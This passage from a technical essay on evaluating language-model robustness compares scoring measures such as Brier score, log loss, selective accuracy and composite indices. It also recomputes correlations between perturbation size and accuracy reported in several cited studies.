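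Elsewhere the researchers are more careful, and describe the link between a No and a lack of understanding as an assumption. They say they can't determine from the design why GPT-4o answered No, and that the −100 rule makes it "difficult to draw conclusions on the causes of incorrect responses". They also list as an assumption that log-probabilities measure confidence, and say the main task for future work is to measure confidence better.

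Adding pairs with a wrong description would have helped distinguish between some of these explanations. A model that rejects all altered code would answer No to matched and mismatched pairs alike, whereas one that can still match descriptions to code would give Yes a higher probability on the matched pairs. Mismatched pairs would also make the clean result more informative, because a model that always answers Yes would have scored 100% on the clean questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) handles this by taking the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where Yes is right and one for questions where No is right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

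Running the altered code would test the third explanation. If most of it fails to run, the question needs new wording, such as "Would this code match its description if the hidden characters were removed?"

Questions with numerical answers avoid much of the ambiguity, since caution doesn't usually produce a wrong number. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, scattered hidden characters through GSM8K problems. At the lightest setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5% and Qwen3-30B's from 95.6% to 57.5%. When told to remove the noise before answering, Qwen scored 72.8%. Models can evidently understand text with many hidden characters in it, so it is less likely that GPT-4o understood nothing at the smallest setting. However, these models were newer than GPT-4o and worked on prose rather than code.

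### Better scores on one data set

Suppose a model answers 100 Yes/No questions correctly on clean input, each with a confidence of 0.90. Two perturbations each leave 80 answers right, 40 of them at 0.90 and 40 at 0.80. The 20 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.60 under the first perturbation and 0.95 under the second.

Two of the alternatives are standard scores for probabilities. With two options and a correct-answer probability of *p*, they are

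$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Lower is better for both. The table compares them with the hidden-character score and some simpler measures.

| Measure | Clean | Unsure errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when wrong | None wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |
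| Hidden-character score | 90 | 66 | 66 |
| Correct-answer probability | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy, confidence when right and the hidden-character score are the only measures that do not distinguish the two perturbations. The first three rows together give the clearest description. They require no new formula, and they show that the second perturbation produces errors a confidence check would miss. Average confidence over all answers would mislead, because it is higher with the second perturbation (0.87) than with the first (0.80), which makes the model look steadier when its errors are more dangerous.

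The simplest single score is the change in the probability of the correct answer, which fell by 0.14 in one case and 0.21 in the other. This score treats a wrong answer given with probability 0.95 as worse than one given with probability 0.60, which the −100 rule can't do. The hidden-character researchers could have calculated it by also saving the probability of Yes when the model answered No. OpenAI's list of alternative tokens would normally have contained that probability.

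### Proper scoring rules

Correct-answer probability rewards overconfidence when it is used to compare or train models. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time. If it always assigns a probability of 0.70 to its chosen answer, its average correct-answer probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always assigns 1.00, the average rises to 0.70, although its answers are no more accurate.

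The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem. They are *proper scoring rules*, which *ConfTuner* (2025) defines as rules under which no reported probability has a lower expected loss than the true one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with an honest report of 0.7. The next table gives the expected scores for a model that is right 70% of the time, and adds the hidden-character score with a clean average of 90.

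| Reported confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Hidden-character score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 32 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 66 |

The two proper scores are best when the reported probability is 0.70. The hidden-character score keeps improving as the model overstates its confidence, because higher confidence raises the score on right answers and doesn't lower it on wrong ones. Accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule either, because it doesn't depend on the reported probability once the answer is fixed.

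The choice between the two proper scores depends on how heavily confident errors should count. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence scores 0.98 on the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 on log loss, which has no maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* favors log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic. In a robustness test, however, one or two bizarre items can decide the log loss result. Log loss also needs a probability for the correct answer, which a commercial interface may not list if it is very low. The Brier score barely depends on whether that missing probability is 0.001 or 0.00001. On the other hand, the change in log loss equals the average change in log-probability from the paired test with its sign reversed, so a tester who has run that test already has it.

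A single Brier score doesn't show why a model did badly. In the worked example, the model with confident errors scored 0.20 with 80% accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 72% of the time and always reported 0.72 would also score 0.20. Accuracy belongs next to the score because it helps distinguish the first model, which needs better confidence estimates, from the second, which needs to answer more questions correctly.

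Some testers need one number that rewards both correct answers and calibrated confidence, particularly when they use it to train a model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p*².

$$p\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) - (1-p)\,p^2 = p^2$$

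An answer that is more likely to be right therefore always has a higher expected reward. In the worked example, the reward is 0.71 when the model is unsure of its wrong answers and 0.60 when it is confident in them. If the penalty were log loss, a less likely answer could have the higher expected reward. An answer with a 1% chance of being right would get −0.05, while one with a 27% chance would get −0.31, so the model would score higher by choosing the answer it rates as almost certainly wrong.

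When there are more than two options and the model picks a wrong one, its confidence in that option doesn't determine the probability it gave the right one, so the score depends on which of the two the formula uses. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, stores only the chosen answer and its confidence *c*, and uses (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one. In the earlier example, where a model picks a wrong option at 0.45, the score is 0.20 whether the right option had a probability of 0.44 or 0.01. The benchmark's log score has the same limitation, because it uses 1 − *c* for wrong answers. Log loss computed on the correct option is 0.82 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

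Refusals count as wrong for accuracy, but a probability score also requires assigning them a confidence. Excluding them would make a model that refuses the hard questions look better calibrated than it is. *ConfidenceBench* replaces each refusal or unreadable reply with a random choice among four options at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but a robustness report still needs a separate count of refusals.

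### Accuracy at a fixed share of accepted answers

The last row of the worked example shows how many of the model's 50 most confident answers are correct. All 50 are correct when the model is unsure of its wrong answers, but only 30 are when it is confident in them, because the 20 wrong answers then rank above all the correct ones.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the share of answers accepted *coverage* and the error rate among them *selective risk*. The area under the curve of risk against coverage is a common summary, but one or two points on the curve are easier to interpret. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage.

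Fixing the share of answers accepted, rather than the threshold, keeps the comparison fair. With a threshold of 0.85, the clean run would accept all 100 answers, the run with unsure errors 40 and the run with confident errors 60, so the three accuracies would cover different numbers of answers. However, a deployed system normally has a fixed threshold, so a tester assessing a particular system should also report the share it accepts.

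*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the accuracy of 20 models at different levels of coverage on 524 unperturbed items. It measured confidence by asking each model whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it, so the results don't carry over directly to log-probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all items and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. GPT-5.4 rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no gain, because it kept 96.6% of its answers and was as accurate on the ones it withdrew as on the ones it kept.

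DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell instead, from 85.3% on all items to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%. Cacioli concludes that a system relying on this model's confidence would select its errors. The recorded data support this, but the pattern is suspiciously strong. The answers DeepSeek-R1 withdrew were 98.6% correct, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.031. Reversing every response would give 0.969, compared with 0.717 for the best of the other models. A model whose responses separate right from wrong this well probably misread the question, or the scoring program swapped the two replies. A tester who saw only an average confidence would have missed the problem.

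Tied confidence scores are a practical problem for this measure. Cacioli's two questions allow only four levels of confidence, so a cutoff at 30% often falls among answers with the same score, and which ones count can then depend on their order in the file. Log-probabilities produce fewer ties, except in models whose confidence is always near 1. Averaging over all the ways to break a tie gives a result that doesn't depend on that order.

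### A composite index for images

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) gave seven vision-language models multiple-choice questions in chemistry and mathematics, with images that they had blurred, rotated, cropped or reduced in contrast. Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI) is the unweighted average of four terms, and a higher score means the model is less robust.

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\left(1-\frac{A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}\right) + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{pert}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{clean}}\right| + \left(1-\frac{H_{\text{pert}}}{H_{\text{clean}}}\right) + F\right]$$

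Here *A* is accuracy and ECE is calibration error. *H* is the entropy of the answers across the whole test, so the third term grows when a model starts giving the same answer to many questions. *F* weights each type of harmful flip by its severity. The index covers more than the hidden-character score does, and the third term can reveal an answer bias that accuracy alone would not.

The terms don't combine well, though. Accuracy loss and *F* both respond to harmful flips, while the calibration term counts an improvement as damage because it takes the absolute value. When a model provides no confidence, Rehman and Shafique average the other three terms and say this neither penalises nor favours the model. That is true only if the missing term would have equalled the average of the other three. If the calibration term were 0.04 and the others were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, the index would be 0.16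 with calibration and 0.20 without it, so the model would look less robust only because it reported no confidence.

Some published values are hard to reconcile with the formula. On the mathematics questions, LLaVA-NeXT scored 32.41% on the clean images and averaged 32.41% on the altered ones, but its RCI is 0.203. InternVL2.5-8B lost 2.5 points and has a better RCI of 0.120. With no accuracy loss, LLaVA-NeXT's other terms would have to total 0.81, or 0.61 if the calibration term was missing. Its average and maximum RCI are also identical, which suggests that nothing changed from one type of damage to the next. The table doesn't list the terms separately, so readers can't tell which ones produced the score.

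Claude Opus 4.7 has an RCI of 0.298 on one chemistry test where its clean accuracy was zero. The first term divides by clean accuracy, so the index should be undefined. Rehman and Shafique say the zero recurred in repeated runs and decline to attribute it to a single cause, but they don't explain how they calculated the index. The same model averaged 13.59% on that test after they cut away parts of the images. Removing information shouldn't raise accuracy, so a fault in the prompt or in how answers were read seems at least as likely to explain the zero as hard questions.

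Rehman and Shafique define a second index, T-RCI, for images they cropped progressively from one side. One of its five equally weighted terms is the size of the crop. In their example from a chemistry question, T-RCI rose from 0 to 0.15 while the answer stayed right, which they interpret as an early warning of failure. But at a crop of 0.6, the size term alone adds 0.12, whatever the model does. They report that leaving the term out gives nearly the same overall pattern, with a correlation of about 0.95. That supports their comparison of models across the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the rise in T-RCI was an early warning, because an index that includes the size of the perturbation will rise with it even for a model that never changes an answer.

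## Reading a negative correlation between perturbation size and performance

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Zhu, Wen and Chen, 2024), the hidden-character study, reports the correlation between the size of each kind of change and the model's performance. Most of the correlations are strongly negative, but their strength is not a reliable measure of how fragile a model is. GPT-4o got almost every altered item wrong, yet its correlations are mostly weaker than those of the two GPT-3.5 models, which still got many right.

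### Recomputing the published values

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It is −1 if every point lies on a falling line, +1 if every point lies on a rising one, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend.

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar x)^2 \, \sum (y-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here *x* is the size of the change, *y* is accuracy, and the bars mark averages. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 under reordering, the six sizes run from 0 to 100% and average 50. The six accuracies average 53.1. The clean point is 50 below the average size and 46.9 above the average accuracy, so it adds −50 × 46.9, or about −2,345, to the top of the fraction. With all six points included, the result is

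$$r = \frac{-5{,}607}{\sqrt{7{,}000 \times 4{,}617}} = -0.986$$

The published value is −0.98. For each of the other conditions, the next table shows the published value first, then the value recomputed the same way.

| Model | Reordering | Invisible characters | Deletions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | −0.98, −0.99 | −0.87, −0.85 | −0.94, −0.93 | −0.90, −0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | −0.85, −0.84 | −0.91, −0.81 | −0.83, −0.80 | −0.66, −0.91 |
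| GPT-4o | −0.64, −0.64 | −0.67, −0.67 | −0.65, −0.65 | −0.97, −0.66 |

Eight of the twelve pairs agree to within 0.03. The worst mismatch is for GPT-4o on look-alikes, where the published correlation is −0.97. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 1% at the smallest perturbation size and then stayed between 0.3% and 1%, which gives a correlation of −0.66. The published table lists −0.66 for the model just above GPT-4o, whose averages give −0.91. A misplaced entry could explain the −0.66, but not the −0.97. The error matters because −0.97 suggests that GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily as look-alikes increased, when almost all of the drop came at the smallest size.

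### Averages and single responses

The confidence scores for the same GPT-3.5 condition average 95.5, 54.8, 38.4, 26.9, 11.3 and 3.6 at the six sizes. The correlation between these averages and size is −0.96, but the published value is −0.72. For GPT-4o under deletions, with the clean point left out, the correlation calculated from the averages is +0.89, but the published value is 0.01. These differences are too large to come from rounding. Zhu, Wen and Chen probably used averages to correlate accuracy with size, but used single responses for confidence.

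Averaging removes the differences between responses at the same size, so it makes a trend look tighter. With equal numbers of responses at each size, the two kinds of correlation are related by

$$r_{\text{single}} = r_{\text{averages}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between sizes}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

When each response is scored 1 or 0 for accuracy, differences between perturbation sizes account for only 31% of the variance, so the correlation shrinks from −0.99 to −0.55. The paper doesn't give confidence scores for individual responses, but they can be approximated by assigning every right answer at a given size the confidence implied by the score formula.

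| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), reordering | Six averages | 1,800 single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.99 | −0.55 |
| Confidence score | −0.96 | About −0.70 |

The −0.70 is close to the published −0.72, which supports the explanation. Correctness and the confidence score have nearly equal correlations on averages, and the confidence score has the stronger one on single responses. Comparing the published −0.98 with −0.72 therefore gives the false impression that hidden characters affect correctness much more regularly than confidence. The confidence score's stronger correlation on single responses doesn't show much about confidence, because the score already penalizes every wrong answer.

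### A sudden collapse

Suppose a model scores 100% on clean input and 0% at all five other sizes. The top of the fraction is −5,000, and

$$r = \frac{-5{,}000}{\sqrt{7{,}000 \times 8{,}333}} = -0.65$$

GPT-4o's correlations are all close to this value, apart from the erroneous −0.97. They reflect a model that failed at the first alteration, so its performance could fall no further. A drop from 100% to 99% at the first size, with no further change, would also give −0.65.

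When performance drops in a single step, the correlation depends on how many sizes the tester chose. With *n* evenly spaced sizes, including the clean one, it is −√(3/(*n* + 1)). The same drop gives −0.87 with two altered sizes and −0.50 with ten, so testing more sizes makes the model look less affected.

Zhu, Wen and Chen also recalculated GPT-4o's correlations without the clean point. The correlation for deletions changed from −0.65 to +0.94, which would suggest that more hidden characters helped. However, GPT-4o gave only 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 right answers out of 300 at the five perturbation sizes. A significance test on these five data points gives a p-value of 0.015, but a trend test on all 1,500 responses gives about 0.34.

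The researchers' written conclusion describes the results better than their correlation coefficients do. They call GPT-4o's few correct answers outliers and say that its performance depends on whether the code is altered but has no valid relationship to how much the code is altered.

### A strong correlation with a small loss

A linear decline in performance from 100% to 98% and one from 100% to 0% both have a correlation of −1. They differ in slope, which *r* doesn't measure.

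Real results are just as misleading. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words with neighbouring-key typos or swaps of two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" at the same rates. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the curves. BoolQ contains Yes/No questions about a passage, and PIQA requires a choice between two ways of doing an everyday physical task.

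| Model, test and change | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ, swapped letters | 87.5 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 68.6 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, GSM8K, swapped letters | 84.5 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 33.8 | 16.3 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA, wrong keys | 75.8 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 | 50.5 | −0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA, fillers | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.3 | −0.69 |

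Gemma lost 19 points and Qwen lost 68, but their correlations are almost the same. Llama lost half a point with the fillers, which is probably noise. The correlation for the fillers is still stronger than the −0.64 for GPT-4o under reordering, where the loss was nearly total.

### Where a straight line fails

Llama's results with wrong keys show how a floor on performance can weaken the correlation. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores about 50%, and Llama had fallen to that level by the time 20% of words were altered. Adding the result for 30% of words weakens the correlation from −0.99 to −0.90 because Llama was already guessing.

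The correlation also depends on how straight the decline is. With deletions, the accuracy of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 fell from 35% at the first size to 11% at the last. With reordering, the June 2023 version was more accurate at every size, falling from 73% to 16%. Yet the correlation is −0.80 for deletions and −0.99 for reordering, because accuracy fell in a straighter line with reordering. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is −1 for both. It isn't affected by the curve, but it still doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

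Performance can also fall and then recover as the perturbation grows. Capitalising half the letters of a question at random makes it hard to read, but capitalising all of them produces something like a headline. If accuracy were 90%, 60% and 90% with none, half and all of the letters capitalised, *r* would be zero despite the 30-point drop in the middle. In the hidden-character study, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 got 145 items right with invisible characters at 80% and 170 at 100%. This rise is about two standard errors, but it is the largest of several small reversals, so chance may account for much of it.

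Pooling different kinds of change can produce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose a model scores 90% with typos in 5%, 10% or 15% of the words, and 60% when a tester deletes 30%, 40% or 50% of them. Within each kind, size makes no difference. Across all six results, *r* is −0.92, because the more harmful kind was also tested at larger sizes. The kind of change can also matter more than its strength. In tests by Shimgekar and colleagues, a random word did more harm than a mild insult.

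Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, provides an example of how pooling different kinds of perturbation can mislead. The study expanded 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of seven kinds, each with five levels. Across all kinds, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on clean problems to 65% at level 5. Part of this drop comes from questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to object. o4-mini did so only about 7% of the time. With paraphrases, typos, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences and padding, it kept at least 80% of its clean accuracy at every level.

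Golsefid attributes all four models' fall at level 5 to the impossible premises, which can't be right for the smallest model, phi4-mini. It handled 47% of the impossible premises correctly, but its accuracy across all level-5 tests was 41%. The other tests must therefore have lowered its average.

Larger perturbations may also destroy the information needed to answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues swapped letters in 10% of the words and examined 237 GSM8K answers that had been right on the clean text. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A changed number usually makes the answer key wrong, and larger perturbations change more numbers. If a problem has four two-digit numbers, each as likely to be hit as any other word, the chance that at least one changes is 34% when 10% of words are altered and 76% when 30% are. Part of the steep decline on GSM8K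 is therefore probably due to altered problems rather than models misreading them.

The position of an edit can matter more than the amount. In another of their tests, the researchers used problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. They swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equally long part that was needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when they edited the irrelevant sentence and by 21 points when they edited the needed part.

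### What a graded decline supports

In a controlled paired test, the tester chooses the perturbation size and uses the same questions at every size, so a decline can't be caused by harder questions at the larger sizes. If the settings and scoring also stay the same, and the edits are placed at random and don't change the correct answer, a steady fall in accuracy is good evidence that this kind of edit lowers the model's accuracy on these questions, and that larger edits lower it more on average across the sizes tested. It doesn't show that every question gets harder, or that another kind of edit would have the same effect.

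The hidden-character study meets most of these conditions. The same 300 items appeared at all six sizes, so its results are good evidence that more hidden characters made the GPT-3.5 models answer "No" more often. However, the researchers inserted the characters starting from the beginning of the code. At 20%, they therefore seem to have altered only the opening lines, and each larger size reached further down. Some of the sharp initial drop could come from damage to the opening lines, which often name the function and its inputs. Random placement would have separated the effect of the characters' position from the effect of their number.

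A decline in performance also doesn't show what caused it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that misspelled words break into unusual tokens, which disrupt the model's processing. In their filler tests, accuracy never fell by as much as 5 points, even at 30%, so longer text alone can't explain the losses.

A more direct test of fragmentation gave less clear results. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with harmless padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters. Both misspelled versions had about eight times as much token fragmentation as the padded one, so if fragmentation were the main cause, the swapped letters should have done more harm than the padding. In the main experiment, swapping letters at the same nominal rate, 10% of words, cut the same model's score from 69.8% to 42.0%. Because results differed this much between two set-ups in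 one paper, a figure like "10%" isn't enough for another tester to reproduce the result.

Recording the actual size of each edit helps. Golsefid measured every altered problem and moved it to another level if the change was smaller or larger than intended. The levels may then contain different problems, so the comparison is no longer fully paired. Keeping every item at every intended level and using the measured size in the analysis avoids this.

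### Correlations across models

A correlation between robustness and performance across models differs from a correlation between perturbation size and performance. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on six datasets and found that performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. That share is the square of the correlation, which is about +0.96. Each point in the correlation is one model on one dataset, and robustness is the share of questions that get the same answer under all 24 combinations of wording, number of worked examples, added noise and temperature. Perturbation size isn't a variable, so the result doesn't show how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

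Much of the trend comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. On IMDB film reviews, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, and they answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, they averaged 45% and were far less consistent. Models with similar scores on one dataset can still differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by less than a point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

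Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that the models were far more consistent than chance would predict. Their chance figure assumes that every question is equally hard and that the 24 answers to it are independent. Under those assumptions, a model with 80% accuracy would almost never get all 24 answers to a question right. But a model that always answers the same 80% of questions correctly, and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others, is 100% consistent. Beating the chance figure may mostly show that some questions are harder than others.

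The paper also cites results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which has its own robustness score. Across the 14 models listed for its financial dataset, FinQA, the correlation between performance and robustness is −0.11. It is negative because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 4% of the items right but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. Its robustness score was high because the performance of a model that nearly always fails can't vary much. Without this model, the correlation is +0.61.

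Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness will improve as models master a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it. Their data suggest that models are steadier on easy tasks. But they tested only light changes, and *Brittlebench* found that typos lowered scores by several points even in the largest models it covered. Results for GPT-5.4 are another reason for caution. It scored about the same on clean questions with reasoning off (90.8%) and on high (90.5%), but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that wrong keys lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning on high. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two losses is uncertain.

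### Better summaries

The best summary is the curve of performance against perturbation size, showing the result on unperturbed inputs, every tested size and an interval around each point. Brown and colleagues recommend one curve for typical perturbations and another for the worst ones a search can find. They also suggest marking the lowest acceptable performance and preferring models that tolerate larger perturbations before falling below it.

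A plot of accuracy against perturbation size can show that one model overtakes another as perturbations grow. On clean GSM8K problems, Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% and Gemma 2 9B scored 80.4%. With wrong-key typos in 5% of words, Gemma led by 1.5 points, and at 30% it led by 16. The correlations, −0.99 for Qwen and −0.98 for Gemma, are too similar to help in choosing between the models.

If a report needs a single number, the loss in accuracy at a perturbation size that users are likely to produce is more useful than *r*. So is the area under the curve of accuracy loss against perturbation size. Dividing that area by the largest size gives the average loss over the range from zero to that size.

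$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{s_{\max}} \sum_{k} \frac{L_k + L_{k+1}}{2}\,(s_{k+1}-s_k)$$

The third is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to half its clean value, found by linear interpolation between the two nearest points. The table gives all three for each of four curves from the hidden-character study.

| Model and change | *r* | Loss at 20% | Average loss | Half the accuracy gone at |
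|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), look-alikes | −0.83 | 13 points | 26 points | Not reached |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), reordering | −0.99 | 27 points | 48 points | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024), deletions | −0.80 | 65 points | 72 points | Below 20% |
| GPT-4o, reordering | −0.64 | 99 points | 89 points | Below 20% |

The losses rank the curves by harm, but the correlation is weakest for the curve with the greatest loss. The last row also shows that the design needed smaller perturbations. GPT-4o had already failed at the smallest size tested, so the data don't show whether it would have tolerated 5% or a single hidden character. Its average loss of 89 points depends on the assumption that accuracy fell evenly between 0 and 20%.

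On tests where guessing earns points, the halfway mark should be midway between the model's starting accuracy and chance. Llama's accuracy on PIQA started at 75.8% and never fell to half of that, but it did fall to 62.9%, halfway to the 50% expected from guessing, when wrong-key typos affected about 7% of words.

Golsefid uses a similar measure, the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of its clean value. For GPT-4o mini, this was level 1 with irrelevant sentences and level 3 with padding. Levels differ in size between kinds of change, so these results don't show that irrelevant sentences are more harmful per word than padding.

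*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) summarises curves for diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones with a Robustness Degradation Index (RDI), the relative drop in accuracy at each noise rate. On GSM8K with swapped letters, the area under the RDI was 0.525 for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and 0.701 for LLaMA 3 8B, so LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The noise rates stop at 0.30 and a model can't lose more than all its accuracy, so the unscaled area couldn't exceed 0.30. The researchers must have rescaled it, and anyone comparing areas between studies needs to know how.

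Like other measures of relative drop, the index can also favor a model that is less accurate overall. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, LLaDA had a better (lower) average RDI than LLaMA 3, 0.319 against 0.408. But LLaDA's accuracy fell from 18.5% on clean questions to 12.8% under noise, while LLaMA 3's fell from 54.5% to 32.3%, so LLaDA was right less than half as often on the noisy questions. Yadav and colleagues advise reading the index together with accuracy.

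A regression can separate the effect of altering a question at all from the effect of the alteration's size. For question *i* at size *s*, let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

$$y_{is} = a_i + \gamma\,[s>0] + \beta s + \text{error}$$

The term *a*ᵢ accounts for the question's difficulty. The bracket is 1 for any altered version and 0 for the clean one, so γ is the immediate jump and β is the further change as the perturbation grows. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 under reordering, accuracy drops 14 points immediately, then another 14 points for each 20% of characters altered. For GPT-4o under deletions, accuracy drops 99.6 points immediately, then rises 0.2 points for each 20%, so the +0.94 correlation is no longer misleading. A straight line still won't fit a curve that levels off at a floor or reverses direction, so the tester should plot the fitted line over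 the data.

The standard errors have to be grouped by question, as in a paired test with several versions of each item. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues grouped them this way for their 237 answers, but they mention no grouping for a larger regression on 4,160 results, which included the same questions at several perturbation sizes and for several models. That regression gave a p-value below 10⁻⁸¹ for token fragmentation. The link between fragmentation and wrong answers may well be real, but the repeated questions probably make the p-value far too small.
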